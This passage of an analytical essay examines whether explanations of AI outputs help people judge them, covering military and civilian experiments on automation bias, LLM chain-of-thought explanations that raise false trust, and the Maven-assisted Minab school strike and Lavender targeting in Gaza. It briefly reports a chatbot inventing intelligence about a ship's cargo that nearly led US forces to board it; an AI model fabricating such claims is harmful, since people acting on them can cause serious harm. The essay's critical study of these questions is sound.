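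It is also unclear whether participants made better decisions, because Shereshevsky compares approval of AI and human recommendations but not of sound and unsound ones. Closing the approval gap was an improvement if all the proposed strikes were justified, but if some were not, the extra detail may have persuaded participants to approve bad strikes they would otherwise have refused.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but this finding too depends on the comparison with human analysts. An officer who approves 95% of analysts' recommendations and 90% of the software's prefers the analysts, but may still be approving far too many of both. The experiments therefore don't rule out hasty approvals like those that newspapers' intelligence sources alleged in Gaza. Analysts there reportedly took about 20 seconds, according to *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024). Survey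 participants also don't have to work through a long queue of targets, whereas Shereshevsky illustrates the possible scale of AI targeting with a system that produces fifty a day. Shereshevsky also warns that the research is a single study with clear limitations.

The experiments are still good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine. They show that the source of a recommendation and the information that comes with it can both change what military personnel approve.

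### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured responses to right and wrong advice separately, though they did not test explanations. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds per picture to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After the cadets answered, an AI or a human analyst usually recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

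The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The percentages are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

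Kahn and colleagues count the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This appears to overstate aversion considerably. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and they received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials. The table has almost exactly that number, so the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so this probably describes most of the 229 cases.

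The result on automation bias does not have this problem, because nobody can switch to a wrong answer without having been right first. But it may reflect how well people could identify aircraft as much as how they respond to AI. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer, whereas most cadets had good reason to. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

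The cadets also paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is encouraging because a commander can ask for a test record even if nobody can explain an output. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of how the adviser was described, so listening more to the better-tested adviser could not have made the cadets more accurate.

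### Trainee officers and labels on a video

In an Australian simulation, the AI made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to protect colleagues with a remotely controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared who might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

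Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. In one of the two sets of clips, participants did much worse when the stranger was carrying a camera instead of a rifle.

Participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, or because they could look at the stranger for themselves. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that such labels are harmless or useless. But it suggests that people may give an output little weight when they think they can see the answer directly. Explaining the output would then be unlikely to help.

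### What the civilian experiments found

Researchers have done far more experiments of this kind with civilians, and the results conflict. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw an AI's explanations sometimes deferred to it without evaluating its suggestions. In another 2021 study, by Gaube and colleagues, physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's advice. But *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites a systematic review in which relying on AI too little was more common than relying on it too much.

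Public officials may also treat advice differently depending on whom it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which counts against simple automation bias. But they also tended to follow advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. An explanation that mentioned an applicant's background could encourage this, even if it faithfully described how the algorithm reached its advice.

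*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than the person alone, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

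Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test. If a caseworker alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 90% and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a failure. But where the law requires a person to decide, the agency can't use the AI alone, and it may care more about the improvement from 70% to 85%. Combinations can do worse on average than the better of the two alone and still do much better than the unaided person. The average loss also shows that people often fail to recognise when the AI's answer is better than their own.

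In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in this analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. Most had not. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included such feedback.

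In experiments with explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.11 to 0.48 worse. In experiments with both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

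These results are consistent with the idea that explanations could become useful when people also learn the outcomes. A caseworker who sees the reasons for each fraud score and later learns which cases were really fraud can discover that scores based on a shared address are often wrong. Without the outcomes, the reasons can only make the score sound more or less convincing. However, none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

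Military users may get very little of this feedback. If a commander refuses a strike, nobody may ever find out whether the man in the car was a fighter, and if the commander approves it, the evidence may be destroyed. A benefits agency gets more feedback, but it is uneven, because people whose claims are wrongly refused may appeal, while those who are wrongly paid have no reason to. Both could at least train staff on old cases with known outcomes.

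### When a language model writes the explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested explanations on people who could follow them but mostly could not check the answers. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

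Participants saw the model's answer either alone or with its full chain of thought, a summary of the chain of thought, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
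| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures do not support this for chains of thought. Participants who saw one accepted many more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones, so they judged better. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument is more like the persuasive explanation in the invented example because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though by less than it raised acceptance of right ones.

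All these differences are uncertain, because each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments on both sides amounts to about seven answers, which could easily be chance. Showing both sides is still an attractive idea, because a person who cannot check an answer directly can at least compare the arguments for and against it.

The experiment gives stronger reason to distrust people's sense that they understand an AI. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer. The chain of thought may not have been an accurate record either, but R1 had at least produced it before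 answering.

An explanation that people find unhelpful could be a useful warning. When participants rated a chain of thought as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful text were wrong, so participants were right to be suspicious. A supplier that polished such text to raise its satisfaction scores might remove a sign that helps users catch mistakes.

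Palod and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources let people check an answer against something outside the model's text, and an inconsistency can alert them to a problem without outside information.

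*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI's help to people labelling material. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help, with less than half the odds of choosing the correct label. People who saw only the verdict, or the help without the verdict, also did slightly worse, but these differences were not statistically significant. A wrong verdict may therefore do more harm when it comes with evidence and reasoning. An agency could show staff the evidence first and hold back the verdict until they have formed a view.

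### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps depends largely on whether a person can use it to check the output. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a legal task in which this is relatively easy. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and a reviewer must check that the case meets a list of requirements. People working with the AI generally did better than either people or the AI alone. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most, and they gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones.

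A reviewer can check the file for a required document, but the graduates in the exam experiment had no comparable way to check. Many targeting decisions fall between these cases, since an analyst may be able to replay an intercepted call but not question the people on it. Checking also takes effort, so people may skip it even when it is possible. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best way to reduce automation bias was to encourage users to verify outputs independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

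Whether an explanation helps also depends on how difficult the task is for the person. An explanation adds little if they can already tell what is in the picture, as the Australian trainees may have thought they could. If they have no idea, they may be unable to judge the explanation either. In the exam experiment, participants who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation, judging 80% of cases correctly. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments on both sides, judging 64% correctly, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. These groups were small, but the pattern suggests that explanations may help most when people know enough to evaluate them but still need help reaching an answer.

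Researchers can also make a task harder by choosing difficult questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78% of the model's wrong answers but only 67% of its right ones. The paper attributes this result to the researchers' deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. A government office that deals mainly with routine cases should not expect the same rates.

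Experiments also tend to use many more wrong outputs than a good system would produce. Half the answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment were wrong, which is useful for measuring whether people can spot mistakes. But staff who have seen a system get 500 cases right may be much less alert to the next mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An explanation that helps people catch frequent mistakes in a laboratory may therefore not help them catch a rare one at work.

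*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of the conflicting results, based on the overlap between the person's information and the AI's. If both rely on the same source, as the surveillance team and the model may have done in the lorry example, a person who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation becomes too confident.

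In this model, a perfectly rational person with AI help is always at least as accurate as the person or the AI alone. People who misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's, or who trust the AI too much or too little, can end up less accurate than they would have been alone, or than the AI alone. A more capable AI can even make the combination less accurate. This suggests a use for explanations that most of the experiments did not test. An analyst would benefit from knowing which evidence the AI had that they did not, and may not need to know how it weighed its evidence. A record of the AI's sources would show what evidence it had, and is easier to check than a chart of Shapley values.

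High stakes make people more cautious about machines, as the Israeli participants were when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Caution reduces the number of wrong strikes they approve, but it may also reduce the number of right ones, and it does not help them tell the two apart. Incentives also matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of the over-reliance on AI to badly designed rewards. In its experiment, dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved joint performance, while static ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance. A caseworker with a quota has a reason to accept the software's score quickly, even if it comes with a good explanation.

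Time pressure is probably the largest difference between the experiments on explanations and military use. Palod and colleagues expected participants to take about 20 minutes to complete eight problems and some questionnaires. The commander in the earlier example had ninety seconds for the whole decision, and reading about the model would leave less time to look at the house beside the yard. The cadets had even less time, but they saw no explanations.

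An armed force could fill this gap by running its own exercise with old recommendations whose outcomes it now knows, including wrong ones of the kind its system actually produces. All the officers would work at operational speed with the same background evidence, but only half would see the explanation display. If that half accepted more right recommendations and no more wrong ones, the display would be worth the time it takes to read. If they also accepted more wrong ones, the display would simply have made the system more persuasive.

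## What would an explanation have shown in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials later told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target. The recommendation was wrong, and press reports have traced much of what led to it. Most of those reports rely on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by mid-October.

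### What Maven does and what its users see

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage automatically for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since turned it into a system for planning whole strikes, as Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A strike now goes through roughly these steps:

1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
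2. It suggests targets. Users can ask for a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance.
3. It works out which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes a weapon and a line of attack.
4. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
5. Afterwards, Maven processes the damage reports and produces a new list of targets.

Users do most of this by clicking, dragging and dropping on a single screen, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for them, though the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI. In September, a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That is about five times as many as in 2025.

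Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East. In a March statement quoted by CSET, he said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But a person can approve a target without knowing where its record came from. These accounts of Maven describe what users can do with a target, but not whether the screen shows when someone last confirmed what the building is.

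### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013, satellite images showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base as one compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

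The US military's main target database still listed the site as military, the New York Times reported in March, citing Central Command's preliminary findings. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had spotted changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database, so the strike's planners never saw the note. The Decoder attributes the same finding to the Los Angeles Times. This may not be independent confirmation, since in that account the Defense Intelligence Agency replied to Bloomberg.

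The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Someone may have had images that showed a school and still accepted the label "military".

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said senior officers bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

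Bloomberg's investigation of 18 September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, reported that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team in the Defense Department reviewed the site before the launch.

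The missiles struck the school twice in mid-morning. The first strike hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to a UN fact-finding mission quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The mission concluded on 17 September that the building was the intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, partly because the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US State Department rejected the report.

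The death toll is still uncertain. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The New Arab cites the same media as reporting 168 children and 14 teachers dead, so one of the two accounts is probably mistaken. In March, the International Commission of Jurists (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, although it comes from a government at war with the United States. The UN mission also reported at least 156 deaths.

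### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March, and Central Command received its findings in April. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One source said the review could not run alongside the investigation. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

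Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months. It reportedly blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders can't see how much weight it gives each.

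### People or software?

The early accounts blamed people. On 11 March, the New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and that people would also have reviewed it in the day or two before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new images or searched the internet.

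Six months later, Bloomberg's sources blamed overreliance on AI as well as the bad data. They were involved in the inquiry, so they were probably better placed to know, but they were also anonymous officials, who have an interest in sharing the blame with a supplier. Palantir, which has the opposite interest, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

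These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven did not create the stale entry, and "overreliance on AI" describes what people did. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The site was probably on the list anyway, and the demand for an overwhelming first day came from the Trump administration. But Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and some users thought it was checking the records for them. It could therefore have contributed to the error even if it worked as designed.

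There is also little evidence about what the language model did. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, mainly summarising documents, and says the technology was far from making targeting decisions. Neither account shows that a language model picked the school.

Maven's users believed that it checked whether its records were current, although nobody had told them so, as far as anyone has reported. This makes their mistake slightly different from ordinary automation bias. Explaining individual outputs would have been an indirect way to correct it. A sentence in the training manual saying that Maven does not make this check would have been enough.

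### Reasoning, confidence and provenance

An explanation of Maven's recommendation could have described the model's reasoning, its confidence or where its data came from. The table shows what each kind of explanation could have revealed at each step, if the press accounts are right.

| Step | Model's reasoning | Model's confidence | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lists the school as part of a base | Nothing, as no model is involved | Nothing | Age of the entry and of the images behind it |
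| Analyst's 2019 note stays in another tool | Nothing | Nothing | The note, but only if the tools are linked |
| Officers bypass warnings to re-verify | Nothing | Nothing | How old the entry is and who bypassed the warning |
| Maven recommends the site | That it relied on the "military" label | Probably a high score, because the label fits | That no recent evidence supports the label |
| Commander approves the strike | The same sensible-sounding reason | The same score | A reason to look again before launch |

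Suppose Maven had produced a perfectly faithful explanation: it recommended the site because the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility, and such facilities were first-day priorities. The officer would have found this sensible. The same explanation could have come with hundreds of other targets, and the label may have been correct for most of them.

A counterfactual explanation, such as "Maven would not have recommended the site if the record had listed a school", would have been a little more useful. It would have shown that the recommendation depended on the label, so an officer with time to check one thing would have known what to check. But it would have given no reason to suspect this label more than any other.

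A confidence score would probably have been misleading. A score that ranks targets by importance shows how valuable a target would be if its record were correct. A probability calculated from the record will be high whenever the record is consistent, even if the record is ten years out of date.

A separate model that examined recent images could have given a useful low score. Albergotti reports that such software was available, but reviewers would normally send it a site only after noticing an anomaly themselves. Used this way, the software could not help with a change the reviewers had missed. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this check at Minab.

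A short note beside the recommendation, listing its sources, could have exposed the error directly. It might have shown that the label came from the old database, that the newest image was from 2019 and that nothing more recent confirmed the site's use. Such a note doesn't require access to a network's weights, and a commander could read it in seconds. It counts as an explanation under the US standards institute's broad definition, and it would also have pointed to a remedy, getting a new image.

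But a "last reviewed" field could have shown a recent date and made the Minab entry look more reliable than it was, because people reportedly reviewed the site several times. The record has to include what the reviewer looked at. Someone who read "reviewed in 2025 using an image from 2019" would know that the evidence was old, but "reviewed in 2025" alone would reassure them.

Provenance also covers only the data that went into the system. It could have shown that the entry was old, but not that an analyst had contradicted it in 2019, because that note was in a tool that didn't feed the database. To find the note, someone would have had to link the tool to the database or search both.

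If CNN's sources are right, the military already had some provenance information, a warning on the platform that the intelligence was old, and ignored it. Officers may have ignored the warning because so many entries were old that it no longer seemed important. If, for example, 500 of the first day's 1,000 targets had carried a warning and each took an analyst half an hour to recheck, the work would have taken 250 hours, or about three eight-hour shifts for ten analysts. The real backlog may have been much larger, since analysts reportedly could not update everything before the strikes.

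Even so, the school was a fixed building that planners had selected in advance, and the United States chose the day of the attack, so the decision did not have to be made in seconds. If there was no time to check every old entry, planners could have postponed the unchecked targets. A warning that officers can dismiss with a click leaves the decision to postpone to whoever is in the greatest hurry. A stronger rule would keep a target off the strike list until someone has looked at a recent image or signed a statement explaining why that is unnecessary.

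When a language model writes the intelligence, a missing source can be the most useful clue to an error. Torpey describes a special operations analyst who used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot could probably have explained its claim fluently too. Asking for the original intercept or shipping document would have been a better test, because neither existed.

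### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

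Most of these changes concern the data rather than the model's reasoning, which fits what went wrong at Minab. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features have already caught some anomalies, but judging them also requires knowing how many bad records they miss. If they catch nine stale records out of ten and analysts stop checking records themselves, the tenth may be more dangerous than before, because users will have good reason to believe that Maven checks the records. Maven also can't correct the official databases, so someone still has to fix a flagged entry at its source.

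Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The new checks might make approval more meaningful, but only if commanders give people time to act on the flags.

### Maven's earlier record in Syria and Somalia

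An older case shows an error that better records about a building would not have prevented. During a 2019 US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm.

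Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A saliency map might have shown that it detected the vehicle by its outline, and a confidence score might have been justifiably high. But the commander needed evidence about the men inside, which Maven's detection did not include and neither the map nor the score would have provided.

Single cases may prove little, because people also make terrible mistakes without AI. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause fewer deaths overall despite some horrific accidents. Testing that comparison would require rates of civilian harm in similar strikes with and without the software.

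Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. The headline says the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", which describes the timing but doesn't establish the cause. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with others. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased harm with or without Maven. The analysis therefore gives reason to doubt that AI made these strikes safer, but it can't show that AI made them more dangerous.

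### Lavender and Gospel

The error at Minab was already in the data when Maven processed it, while many of the reported errors in Gaza came from the software's inferences about people.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its use after checking several hundred marked people and finding that it was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said nobody had to examine why the machine had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence.

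The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The military has been more open about Gospel, which it publicly described in November 2023 as a tool for producing targets quickly, with a person making the final decision.

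Other reporting supports neither side completely. The Guardian found a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas members in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the denial. In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one when the war began. That suggests a stricter process than a 20-second check, at least on paper. But one of the Post's sources said some soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. Practice may have varied between units, and no outsider has seen the records that would settle the question.

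If the claimed 10% error rate was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not militants. But Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone, to get more targets. The evidence against the additional people would have been weaker, so an error rate measured at a higher threshold would probably be too low for them. The check behind the 10% figure also depended on intelligence about who was a militant, which could be wrong. The early accounts gave no comparable figure for Gospel.

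An explanation of the model's reasoning could have been more useful here than at Minab. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If a faithful explanation showed that a man's score depended mostly on his phone, an analyst could check when he got it. Provenance would help with this check by showing when the intelligence linking the phone to a militant was collected. Neither the explanation nor the provenance would help much if the analyst had only 20 seconds.

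Some errors would not show up in any explanation of a single score. One of Abraham's sources said that the developers had used a loose definition of "Hamas operative" and had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry in the training data. A model trained on those examples could mark a civilian employee because he did resemble the people labelled as militants. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to check whom the developers had given that label.

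## Are human decisions any easier to explain?

Intelligence officers also choose targets without software, and nobody can directly observe why an officer found one man suspicious but not his neighbour. Judges decide which witnesses to believe, and caseworkers decide whose story sounds odd. Much of this judgment relies on tacit knowledge. If we let people make such decisions, it seems unfair to demand better explanations from a machine.

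Philosophers call this the double-standard argument. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues point out that the brain is largely a black box and that people often invent reasons after deciding. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search the precedents for support. Appeals do little to expose this, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness and can interfere with discretionary decisions only within narrow limits.

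People accept such reasons anyway because they are good enough for practical purposes. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision at least as well as a record of her brain activity would. Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of reasons for machine decisions, such as how heavily each factor counted or what would have changed the result. They support a right to an explanation but object to proposals like that of a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life must be able to give a "full and satisfactory explanation". They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

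The public seems to apply a double standard. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

### Stockings, cords and swapped photographs

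The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

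The shoppers had no good reason to give, so the question almost forced them to invent one. That objection doesn't apply to another experiment, in which students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. But only his behaviour differed between the versions, so it was their dislike of him that had made these traits irritating. An official interviewing an asylum seeker could easily make the same mistake.

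Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. He had first shown some people a useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead.

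Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons pick a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than consulting a memory of their own thinking. Such reports will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. The experiments cannot show how often, since Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' thinking but not part of it. People might therefore observe their own thinking accurately and still miss what caused it. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an appeal tribunal much, because a tribunal also wants to know about outside influences, including the order in which a caseworker read the files.

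Choice-blindness experiments can show that a particular person is giving reasons for a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when switches they mentioned in interviews afterwards are included. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found explanations of the switched choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones.

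A computerised version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar rate, 16.9%. Forgetting does not seem to be the cause. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* switched people's ratings of how sympathetic they found someone, and most participants could still give a rating consistent with their original one. *This is the person you selected* (2014) considers the same error in eyewitness identification, where a witness might defend the identification of someone they never picked.

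### Did they really fail to notice?

People who don't report a switch may still have noticed it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of adolescents reported a switch at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed one.

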